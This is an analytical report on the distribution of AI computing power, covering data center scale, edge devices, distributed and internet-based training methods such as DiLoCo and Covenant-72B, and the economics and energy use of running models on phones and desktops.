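For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The power estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80 percent of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 could plausibly have between 890 and 1,740 megawatts, so it may not be the largest. New Carlisle was still first in the ranking earlier in November. It has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because its Amazon chips do less work per watt than NVIDIA's newer ones.

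The largest site held about 1.5 percent of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2024 and 2.3 percent by the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers it likely that total capacity will grow two- to threefold in 2026, in which case Colossus 2 will hold 2.5 to 3.7 percent at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If the world total triples each year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, so the largest site is growing only slightly faster than the total.

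Google, the largest owner of AI computing power, has none of the five largest sites. By mid-2026, it was running more than a dozen smaller ones in states including Nebraska, Iowa, Ohio and Oklahoma. The largest of these in Epoch AI's data had about 310,000 H100-equivalents. A company can therefore own a lot of computing power without putting most of it in one place.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites Epoch had studied by September 2026 held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, an average of half a percent each. The researchers looked for the largest sites first, so the remaining 56 percent is probably in smaller ones. But most of the sites they study are in the United States, and they may know less about large sites elsewhere.

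Capital spending has grown along with the sites. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, a rise of about 45 to 70 percent. Some of this money pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. In June, Epoch AI expected the five hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings or raise outside money to keep building at the same rate.

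### Computing power at the edge

Data-center chips are only part of the world's hardware for neural networks. Tesla, for example, does most of its inference on computers inside its cars, which Epoch AI doesn't count. The table gives a rough estimate of the computing power in edge devices, using device counts and speeds that are all assumed. The speed for high-end phones is about what Apple advertised for the iPhone 15 Pro in 2023, and many phones in use are slower.

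| Devices | Number | 8-bit operations per second, each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phones | 1 billion | 35 trillion | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Other smartphones | 4 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^21 |
| Home computers with graphics cards | 100 million | 100 trillion | 1 × 10^22 |
| Cars with driving computers | 5 million | 100 trillion | 5 × 10^20 |
| Embedded processors | 100 billion | 100 million | 1 × 10^19 |

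The edge total is 5.4 × 10^22 operations per second. The 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation at the end of 2025 could perform 3.2 × 10^22, and all 20 million sold could perform 4.0 × 10^22. High-end phones alone roughly equal the data centers. With half as many high-end phones, the edge total would fall to 3.6 × 10^22, between the two data center figures, so this estimate can't establish whether edge devices or data centers had more computing power.

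The first assumption behind Digital Gaia, that most of the world's processing capacity sits in small devices, may therefore still have been true on paper in 2025. But the 100 billion embedded processors in the table, the kind of chip Vinge had in mind, provide about 0.02 percent of the edge total. Making each one ten times faster would raise that to only about 0.2 percent. To match the high-end phones, each would have to perform 350 billion operations per second, far more than a thermostat needs.

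Data centers' share of computing power was also growing. If the data center capacity in operation doubles or triples in 2026, it will reach 6.3 to 9.5 × 10^22 operations per second. For the combined capacity of high-end phones to grow as fast, people would have to add 1 to 2 billion such phones in a year without retiring any, but people worldwide buy little more than a billion smartphones of all kinds each year.

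### What a billion phones could do in practice

By these figures, one H100 has about as much computing power as 57 high-end phones. If each phone has 8 gigabytes of memory, the phones have 456 gigabytes in total, compared with 80 for the H100, but that memory is split across separate devices. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on one H100, while a phone could hold only about a ninth of it, even if the owner's apps needed no memory.

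The phones might need less electricity than an H100. At 5 watts each, 57 phones would draw 285 watts, while an H100 draws 700 watts, or nearly 1,500 with its share of the server and other equipment, according to Epoch AI. But a phone battery stores only about 15 watt-hours, so it would be empty after three hours at 5 watts. Phones also have no fan and usually slow down after a few minutes of heavy work to avoid overheating.

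If phones worked only while charging overnight, for six hours a day, and sustained a third of their peak speed, a billion high-end phones would average 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second. That is about the nominal speed of Colossus 2, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Data centers don't always run at full speed either, but the loss is smaller. The sites Epoch AI covers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average.

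The phones' owners would also have to agree. If 1 percent of them did, 10 million of the billion phones would be available, with a combined capacity equal to about 15,000 H100s. Folding@home's peak in 2020 was less than a hundredth of a percent of the nominal capacity of a billion high-end phones. Its calculations needed more precise arithmetic, which is slower, so the comparison understates what the volunteers provided, but probably not by enough to make their share large. Apple or Google could in principle start such a job on many phones through a software update, but the owners would pay for the electricity and battery wear.

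Even 15,000 H100-equivalents would be valuable for work that divides into independent pieces. Training one model across many phones would be much harder, because each of the 57 phones that replace one H100 would have to send, over a home connection, about as much data per step as the H100 did.

### Why owners build more sites

A very large data center is hard to connect to the power grid because the power company must have enough generation and transmission lines to supply it in one place. Microsoft plans to give its Fairwater site in Wisconsin 2,263 megawatts for computers by 2028, the most of any site Epoch AI tracks. With a typical 20 percent extra for cooling and other equipment, it would need about 2,700 megawatts, roughly a quarter of New York City's peak demand. Four sites a quarter the size would need the same total, but each could use its own region's spare capacity. If one connection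 were a year late, only a quarter of the chips would be delayed. A hyperscaler might still prefer one enormous site if it were easy to build, because fast links are cheapest over short distances.

Local opposition has a similar effect. Residents may object to a data center's noise or water use, or fear higher electricity bills, and a local government can stop a project by refusing a permit. A company with ten sites loses less from one refusal than a company with only one.

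Developers also use several sites because they can't always get enough chips in one place. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in 2026 as demand outgrew the available capacity, according to Epoch AI. In April, Anthropic arranged more capacity from Amazon and Google and began renting from CoreWeave. OpenAI, which already rented from several companies, signed an agreement with Amazon in February.

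Owners want every AI accelerator running soon after it arrives, especially while a shortage of memory chips limits the supply of new ones. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 50,000 accelerators waiting for power tie up $1.5 billion to $2 billion. An owner with several sites can install them in whichever building is ready first.

More efficient chips partly offset the limit on power. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing has grown faster, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites has grown by about 40 percent a year. An owner can therefore add computing at an existing site by replacing old chips, without a larger grid connection. But OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2025, and a developer growing that fast still needs new sites or larger connections. A developer whose sites are hundreds of kilometers apart can run separate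 jobs at each one or try to train one model across several.

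## Training one model across distant sites and home computers, 2020 to 2026

Multi-site training uses several data centers under one owner to train one model, while internet training uses the machines of many independent owners, such as people with home computers. In both, the machines must exchange updates over links slower than those inside a data center. A company can lease fiber-optic cable between its sites, but independent owners have only their ordinary internet connections.

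Home connections are too slow for machines to average their gradients after every batch. Epoch AI gives the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 training steps. At 32 bits per parameter and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange of gradients would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets groups of machines train separately for many steps between exchanges. Each group, or learner, holds a full copy of the model. A round works as follows:

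1. All M learners start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each learner trains its copy on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps. The procedure that adjusts the parameters in these steps is the inner optimizer.
3. Each learner m subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones, which gives Δ_m = θ − θ_m. The learners then average these differences: Δ = (1/M) Σ Δ_m.
4. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to adjust θ. All learners start the next round from the result.

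Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and two learners move it to 0.44 and 0.48. The differences from the starting value are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. Subtracting that from 0.50 gives 0.46, the average of the two copies, as in federated averaging. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, so it repeats part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the last round lowered the parameter by 0.02 and the optimizer repeats half of that, the new value is 0.45. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a version called Nesterov momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

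Exchanging once every H steps divides the total data sent by H. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, 500 local steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

The method becomes less efficient as the number of learners grows. Citing measurements by Charles and colleagues (2025), Epoch AI reports that going from one learner to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. It estimates that 10,000 learners would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same quality. By the same rule, a million would need about 15 times as much. Both figures are rough guesses because they extend a trend far beyond the few learners on which it was measured.

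The penalty depends on the number of separate copies, not the number of chips. A developer using DiLoCo therefore does better with 20 powerful participants than with 20,000 weak ones that have the same total computing power.

### Sending less in each exchange

Engineers can also shrink each message. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the data to an eighth. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest.

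In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both to train a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet. They divided most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants exchanged these messages once every 30 steps, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full gradient at every step.

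Discarding 63 of every 64 changes would probably ruin the training, so each participant keeps what it didn't send. In the next round, it adds 95 percent of this remainder to the new change before choosing what to send. If a parameter changes by 0.010 every round, the amount waiting grows to 0.0195 in the second round and 0.0285 in the third, and continues growing until it is among the 64 largest in its block. The amount can't exceed 0.20, however, so some very small changes may never be sent.

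Another improvement, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into parts and synchronizes them at different times. With 30 equal parts and 30 local steps, the learners can exchange one part per step instead of the whole model at once, which cuts the peak load on the link to one thirtieth. They also keep training while a part is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, with little effect on quality. Epoch AI estimates that streaming, local steps and 4-bit numbers together reduce the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100.

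Most of these techniques make the finished model slightly worse. Epoch AI considers the loss modest but notes that developers have not tested many of the techniques at large scale or in combination.

### Splitting the model across machines

Every DiLoCo learner has to hold the whole model. At two bytes each, 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes, before counting gradients and optimizer data. A gaming computer has far less graphics memory than that, so it can only help train a small model or hold part of a large one.

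Researchers have tried several ways to divide a model among machines. In 2020, Ryabinin and Gusev proposed putting different "experts", parts of a model that handle different inputs, on different volunteers' machines. In SWARM, a 2023 method from Ryabinin and colleagues, each machine runs several layers and sends the results to a machine that runs the next ones. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data a machine sends per token but quadruples its computation, so slow links are less of a problem for larger models.

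They are still a serious problem at moderate sizes. For a model 4,096 numbers wide, each machine sends about 8 kilobytes per token on the forward pass alone. A 60-megabit connection can therefore carry about 900 tokens per second, and a single chain of machines would need 35 years to process a trillion tokens. Pluralis Research, a company that develops internet training, restricts the results to a limited set of patterns that take up to 100 times less space. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 35 years to about four months, and several chains can work at once.

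Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the machines that generate attempts can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, according to Epoch AI. Generating attempts used four times as much computation as updating the model. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, the larger INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

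### The largest internet-training runs

In 2024, Prime Intellect announced in *INTELLECT-1* the first worldwide training run for a 10-billion-parameter model and invited anyone to contribute computing power, but Lidin and colleagues classify the run as open only to approved participants. At most 14 took part at a time, each with a server of eight H100s. They trained separately for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 8.3 minutes, so they spent about 82 percent of the time training.

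Nous Research trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience on its Psyche network, which coordinates participants through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* claims that Psyche reduces data transfer by several orders of magnitude.

Lidin and colleagues tested these models, their own Covenant-72B and two models trained in ordinary clusters, all before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). The FLOP figures are 6 × parameters × tokens.

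| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
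| Llama 2 70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B on the first two tests with a little over half the computation. The comparison doesn't show that internet training is more efficient, because the models learned from different text and Covenant-72B finished with a short phase on selected data that included instructions, code and mathematics. After fine-tuning, it beat K2 on a test of competition mathematics, 26.3 percent to 19.1, but lost on simpler arithmetic problems, 63.9 percent to 79.0. The results are good evidence that heavy compression didn't ruin a model of this size. But Llama 2, which it roughly matched, came out in 2023, almost three years earlier.

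Consilience scored no better than random guessing on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question, although its training used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's. The cause could be the data, the training method or something else, so the result isn't clear evidence against training over the internet. It shows only that greatly reducing communication doesn't guarantee a capable model.

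Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes and then synchronized in 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They also report that each participant's connection was limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With a single connection at those speeds, synchronizing would take more than 12 minutes, because uploading a compressed update of about 2 gigabytes takes 143 seconds and downloading the updates of 19 other participants takes another ten minutes. Participants would then have computed only about 62 percent of the time. They probably had more bandwidth than the stated limits suggest, for instance because the limits applied to each GPU.

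Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, so the developers needed protection against useless or dishonest work. A program called a validator tested a sample of the updates by measuring whether each one lowered the model's loss. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A participant who copied someone else's update would tend to fail this check. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and the validator accepted 16.9.

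Hardware ownership was more dispersed than control over the training. The developers chose the model and the data, and during the run they changed how strongly each update adjusted the model. The validator decided whose work counted, and all updates passed through one cloud company's storage service.

### Whether the participants are edge devices

Each participant in the Covenant-72B training run needed at least eight B200s, NVIDIA accelerators made for data centers. Twenty participants with eight each would have 160 accelerators, slightly more than the 144 in two of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s at once. Both runs connected small groups of data-center accelerators over the internet, and neither used phones, laptops or ordinary home computers.

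Pluralis Research has come closer to using edge devices. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers, and its setup instructions require an NVIDIA GPU with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, plus 32 gigabytes of memory in the computer itself. A good gaming PC can meet these requirements, but a phone can't. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 across thousands of GPUs, from high-end machines down to gaming devices. The article favors internet training and is weak evidence of the model's quality. If its description is right, the run had far more participants than Covenant-72B, with much weaker machines.

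CrowdGPT, a community project, also aims to have people train a shared model on their own computers. In August 2026 it released *Crowd-v1*, a model with about 658 million parameters, before any training. The parameters were still random, so the model couldn't produce coherent text, and the release didn't show whether training over the internet would work.

Fully training Crowd-v1, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. A single gaming GPU could do that in about three weeks if it sustained 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s (an assumed figure) and the model fit in its memory. The project would have to train a much larger model to show that its participants can together train something that one of them couldn't train alone.

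Microsoft has also considered using gaming PCs for training. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train on Their Idle PCs* describes a system that divides training into small independent tasks and sends them to consumer devices with spare capacity. Owners would opt in and earn credits, and Microsoft would connect them with companies that need computing power. Tasks that are truly independent avoid the communication problem, but someone still has to combine the results into one model. Microsoft has not announced a product, launch date or rate of pay.

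Salad, a company that rents out home GPUs, lists more than 60,000 active ones a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. If each performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, together they equal about 3,000 H100s. But owners can easily lose money. A high-end gaming card running around the clock uses $40 to $50 worth of electricity a month. Salad's lowest price to customers is 2 cents an hour, or about $14 a month, and the card's owner gets only part of that. Better cards presumably earn more.

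A network that pays for computing also has to check that the work is useful. Promoters of the Pearl blockchain said it turned cryptocurrency mining into AI work. According to a research preprint mentioned in Tom's Hardware, the network ran the equivalent of 320,000 gaming GPUs on random arithmetic and produced no useful AI computation.

### Multi-site training by large owners

A large company that owns every site can choose the hardware, so it doesn't have to deal with strangers or weak computers. It can also buy much faster links between sites. Epoch AI describes how a company that can't get 10 gigawatts of power in one place might divide a training run among ten sites of 1 gigawatt each.

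NVIDIA tested the idea on a smaller scale with its 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4 340B. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs at one site, then on about the same number split between two sites roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. Training across two sites ran at more than 96 percent of the single-site speed. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, reported this figure, and it doesn't measure the quality of the finished model.

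The delay from distance matters little if a training step lasts several seconds, because a signal in optical fiber travels 1,000 kilometers in about 5 milliseconds. Bandwidth matters much more. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient for this model is 680 gigabytes. Sending it once takes 25 hours over a 60-megabit home connection but 5.4 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link. NVIDIA also saved time by running the exchanges within each site at the same time as those between sites.

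Google's work on multi-site methods addresses reliability at least as much as distance. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, divides the chips into groups, called learners, that never wait for one another, so a single failure does not stop the whole run.

A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared version of the model. Each learner regularly reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. Once enough learners have reported, the syncer collects one part of the model from them, calculates an average difference as in ordinary DiLoCo, and sends back the updated part. It may wait briefly for slower learners if there is time before the next exchange. A learner that has stopped misses the update and catches up later.

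The syncer weights each learner by the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step, so learners that have done more work count for more. Suppose that over ten steps each, one learner processes 100 million tokens and another, which has lost half its chips, processes 50 million. Their weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1, so the first learner counts for 80 percent of the average and the second for 20 percent.

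*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives modeled results for clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. The table shows the percentage of time each cluster spends on useful training.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unable to continue with fewer chips | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| 1, able to continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
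| 4 | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

In simulations, 2.4 million chips split among 16 learners do about as well as 150,000 chips with one learner, because each learner has 150,000 chips. Google's real experiments used only thousands of chips and imitated the failures of a much larger cluster.

Training separate copies might also be less efficient. Measurements of earlier versions of DiLoCo suggest that 16 learners would need about 1.7 times as much computation as one. The method would still be worthwhile at 2.4 million chips, where 16 learners get 2.15 times as much useful time as one, but not at 150,000 chips, where they get only 12 percent more. Google reports that its models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, which suggests that the real penalty is smaller, at least at the sizes it tested.

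### Whether internet training can catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet could probably work at the scale of frontier models but was unlikely to reach it this decade. The largest such runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold each year, and Epoch AI estimated that it would close in five and a half years, in 2031.

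The argument that training across distant sites could work depends on techniques that developers had not yet fully used. INTELLECT-1 used only two, local steps and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections, which would take about 64 times as much computation to train because a larger model also needs more text. Covenant-72B was 7.2 times larger than INTELLECT-1, and its training spent less time on synchronization, which supports this part of the analysis.

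Epoch AI was less optimistic about how much hardware these projects could attract. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin, which also pays independent owners to run computers, is worth about $30 billion. That much money would buy an AI data center of around one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these examples, Epoch AI estimated that training runs over the internet could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000.

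Epoch AI added that growth at the current rate could last three to six years, but that estimate seems too long. At 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Frontier training would grow about 100-fold in three years at its current pace, so internet training would still be about 20 times behind even after the full 5,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's figures therefore support its conclusion more strongly than its text suggests.

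The 2026 runs described here also fell short of the trend. Starting from 6 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2025, growth of 20 times a year would require a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which was within the range that internet training had already reached. Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training computation grew about eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or roughly five times a year. That rate only matches the growth of frontier models, and two runs are a weak basis for a trend.

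The gap in hardware may also have been larger than Epoch AI estimated. It put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading data center. But by Lidin and colleagues' figures, a round with an average of 16.9 participants covered about 200 million tokens in 21 minutes. That works out to 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, more than 4,000 times less than the data center. Epoch AI may have counted the chips' theoretical speed or included participants whose work the validator didn't accept.

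Supporters of internet training still expect it to catch up. Fair Observer compares today's data centers to the mainframes that personal computers displaced, and argues that home devices are already paid for and need no cooling plant. But a PC buyer in the 1980s could do useful work on one machine, without help from thousands of others. And participants with B200 servers have to pay for new hardware and cooling. The cost argument fits Pluralis's gaming computers better, although their owners still pay for electricity.

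Lidin and colleagues argue more modestly that internet training lets people pool cheaper hardware and lowers the barrier to training a large model. Their run supports this for groups that can each afford a server with eight accelerators. Epoch AI likewise expects internet training to produce larger open models that remain behind the frontier. Such models could still matter for regulation, because a government that monitors training by watching large data centers would miss a run spread across many small owners.

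## Running trained models on phones and laptops, 2023 to 2026

Home computers working together can't yet train anything close to a frontier model, but a single phone can run a small trained model without a network connection. The phone only has to hold the model's parameters in memory and read them again for every token it generates. Data centers can still hold much larger models, and they can use one reading of the parameters for many users at once, which makes each answer cheaper.

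### How fast one device can generate text

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the parameters from memory and performs about two operations with each one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* treats the time this takes as whichever is longer, the time to do the calculations or the time to move the data. With a single user, moving the data almost always takes longer, so

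tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of parameters read per token

A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. An iPhone 16 Pro can read 60 gigabytes per second from memory, according to *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). It has to read the whole model to generate each token, so it can generate at most 40 tokens per second. That is fast enough for most conversations. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives 10 tokens per second as the old benchmark, based on how fast people read.

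A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens per second for a lone user. That is only slightly faster than on the phone, though the text comes from a much better model.

While the phone generates text, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. At 35 trillion operations per second, the calculations for one token take 0.17 milliseconds, while reading the parameters takes 25 milliseconds. The nominal computing power of the world's phones is therefore a poor guide to how much text they could generate. The arithmetic units are more useful for reading a long prompt, because all its tokens are available from the start and the phone can process many of them together.

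Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023, has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 23.5 gigabytes of memory but reads only about 6.5 gigabytes per token. On a desktop computer that reads 546 gigabytes per second, reading only the active parameters raises the speed limit from 23 to 84 tokens per second. The design suits computers with a lot of fairly slow memory, but it doesn't help a phone that can't hold the whole model.

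### How data centers share one reading among many users

Like Google's first TPU, an H100 can batch requests, using each parameter it loads to compute the next token for several users. In the example above, reading the 70-billion-parameter model takes 21 milliseconds, while calculating one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. The chip could therefore serve about 300 users in nearly the same time as one. Its total output would rise from 48 tokens per second to about 14,000.

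One H100 doesn't have enough memory to do this. The chip must also store intermediate results for every conversation, and the model leaves only 10 of the chip's 80 gigabytes free. If each conversation needs 0.2 gigabytes (an invented figure), there is room for 50. The chip would then generate about 2,100 tokens per second, since it has to read the stored results as well as the model at each step.

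Eight H100s that share one copy of the model have 570 gigabytes of memory left over, enough for 2,850 conversations. If communication between the chips took no time, each would generate about 14,000 tokens per second, nearly seven times as many as the single chip. Fast links therefore make inference cheaper too, although inference doesn't depend on them as much as training does.

How much a lone user loses depends on the hardware. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* estimates that a person who ran a large model alone at a reasonable speed might pay a thousand times as much as a customer of a large provider. It assumes the provider needs 1,000 people using the model at once. If each person uses it for 10 minutes a day, and that use is spread evenly over the day, the provider needs 144,000 users in total.

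This economy of scale favors data centers over phones, but it gives the largest companies little advantage over medium-sized ones. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) calculates that a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, running a batch of about 2,000 conversations at 64 steps per second, produces 128,000 tokens per second. Google has reported hundreds of millions of tokens per second for its Gemini models, so one rack can work efficiently with about a thousandth of Google's traffic.

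A provider can also offer more speed at a higher price. Erdil (2025) modeled the trade-off between cost per token and speed in *Inference economics of language models*, given limits on arithmetic, memory and the network. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the time per token grows with the square root of the model's size, so a model twice as large takes about 41 percent longer. On a single phone or laptop, it takes twice as long, because the owner can't spread the model over more chips.

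### How many questions a local model can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested how many ordinary questions local models could answer without a data center. They counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. They collected about a million questions, each asked without any follow-up. Half were real ChatGPT prompts, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The set also included 38,500 harder multiple-choice questions.

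For the chat prompts, another AI model compared the local model's answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and a win or tie counted as success. For the other questions, the researchers checked answers against a reference. The table shows the best local model of each year on the best local hardware.

| Year | Model | Hardware | Questions answered successfully | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
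| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.0008 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 |

The last column is the success rate divided by the chip's average power. This ratio rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

With more than 20 local models to choose from, the success rate reached 88.7 percent. This figure counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, so it assumes a perfect choice of model for each question. Adding models also makes a lucky correct answer more likely. If 20 people guessed independently at a question with ten options, as in one of the multiple-choice tests, at least one of them would be right 88 percent of the time. The models did much better than guessing, but part of the gain from adding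 models probably comes from luck. The researchers attribute the local models' apparent win over the leading commercial models on reasoning to having more than 20 local candidates and only three commercial ones.

The share of reasoning problems that at least one local model could solve is also unclear. It is 88.3 percent in one chart but 63.0 percent in a table, possibly because the table includes fewer models. If the lower figure is used and chat and reasoning are weighted equally, the models together cover 80.7 percent of questions.

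The chat test may not be sensitive enough to separate the best models. GPT-OSS-120B, the local model, won or tied on 89.2 percent of chat prompts, compared with 81.9 percent for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. On the reasoning problems, GPT-5 scored 82.9 percent and GPT-OSS-120B scored 65.0 percent. It seems more likely that most chat prompts were easy for both models than that the local model was better.

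"Local" also covers machines that few people own. GPT-OSS-120B needs about 60 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, and the study ran it on an Apple desktop with 128 gigabytes. A phone with 8 gigabytes has too little memory to hold it. The 71.3 percent figure is good evidence of what an expensive personal computer could do in late 2025, but not of what phones or ordinary laptops could do.

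### Energy use on a desktop and in a data center

When each machine handled one question at a time, the M4 Max was less efficient than the data-center chips. With the same models, NVIDIA's B200 achieved 1.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt. The B200 also finished sooner, so its accuracy per unit of energy was 1.6 to 2.3 times the M4 Max's. A SambaNova chip achieved 6.5 to 7.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per unit of energy.

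Batching widens the gap. With 64 questions in a batch, the B200 drew about 3.5 times as much power as without batching but gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule. When the two sets of measurements are combined, a batched B200 gives about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max with Qwen3-8B, and 31 times as many with GPT-OSS-120B. These figures leave out cooling and the rest of the server. If those double the data center's energy use, the B200's advantage is still about 15-fold.

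Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless found that local computers could save a lot of energy. They simulated a day with 80.2 million questions, sending easy ones to four small models on M4 Max machines and hard ones to Qwen3-235B on a data-center chip, in batches of 16. Sorting the questions perfectly cut energy use by 80.4 percent compared with sending them all to the large model, and sorting 80 percent of them correctly cut it by 64.3 percent.

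The paper acknowledges that the savings come mainly from using smaller models. A provider could run the same small models in its own data center, where batching would probably save even more. The simulation is good evidence for matching the model to the question but gives little reason to move the work into people's homes.

Data centers also appear to have a price advantage. In August 2025, according to the study, GPT-OSS-120B cost 60 cents per million output tokens from an online provider. At that rate, a $2,500 graphics card would have to generate more than 4 billion tokens to recoup its price, even if electricity were free. At 40 tokens per second, that would take over three years of nonstop use. People still have good reasons to run a model at home, such as keeping their documents private or working without a connection.

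### Tests on a phone and on longer tasks

The study also ran Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on an iPhone 16 Pro and two much larger machines. In the table, the model uses 4 bits per parameter on all three, and the last column is power multiplied by time.

| Device | Correct | Power | Time per question | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 36.8 seconds | 350 joules |
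| Apple M4 Max | 44.5% | 240 W | 3.5 seconds | 840 joules |
| NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 44.5% | 220 W | 2.5 seconds | 550 joules |

The phone was slow and somewhat less accurate, but it used the least energy. It gave about as many correct answers per joule as the batched B200, although the B200 was running a model twice as large, probably at higher precision. If the B200 ran the phone's model at 4 bits, it would very likely give more correct answers per joule than the phone. At 350 joules per question, a 15-watt-hour battery would run out after about 150 questions.

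The phone measurements call for some caution because the study also reports a result for the same model at 16 bits per parameter, which would fill all 8 gigabytes of the phone's memory and leave no room for anything else.

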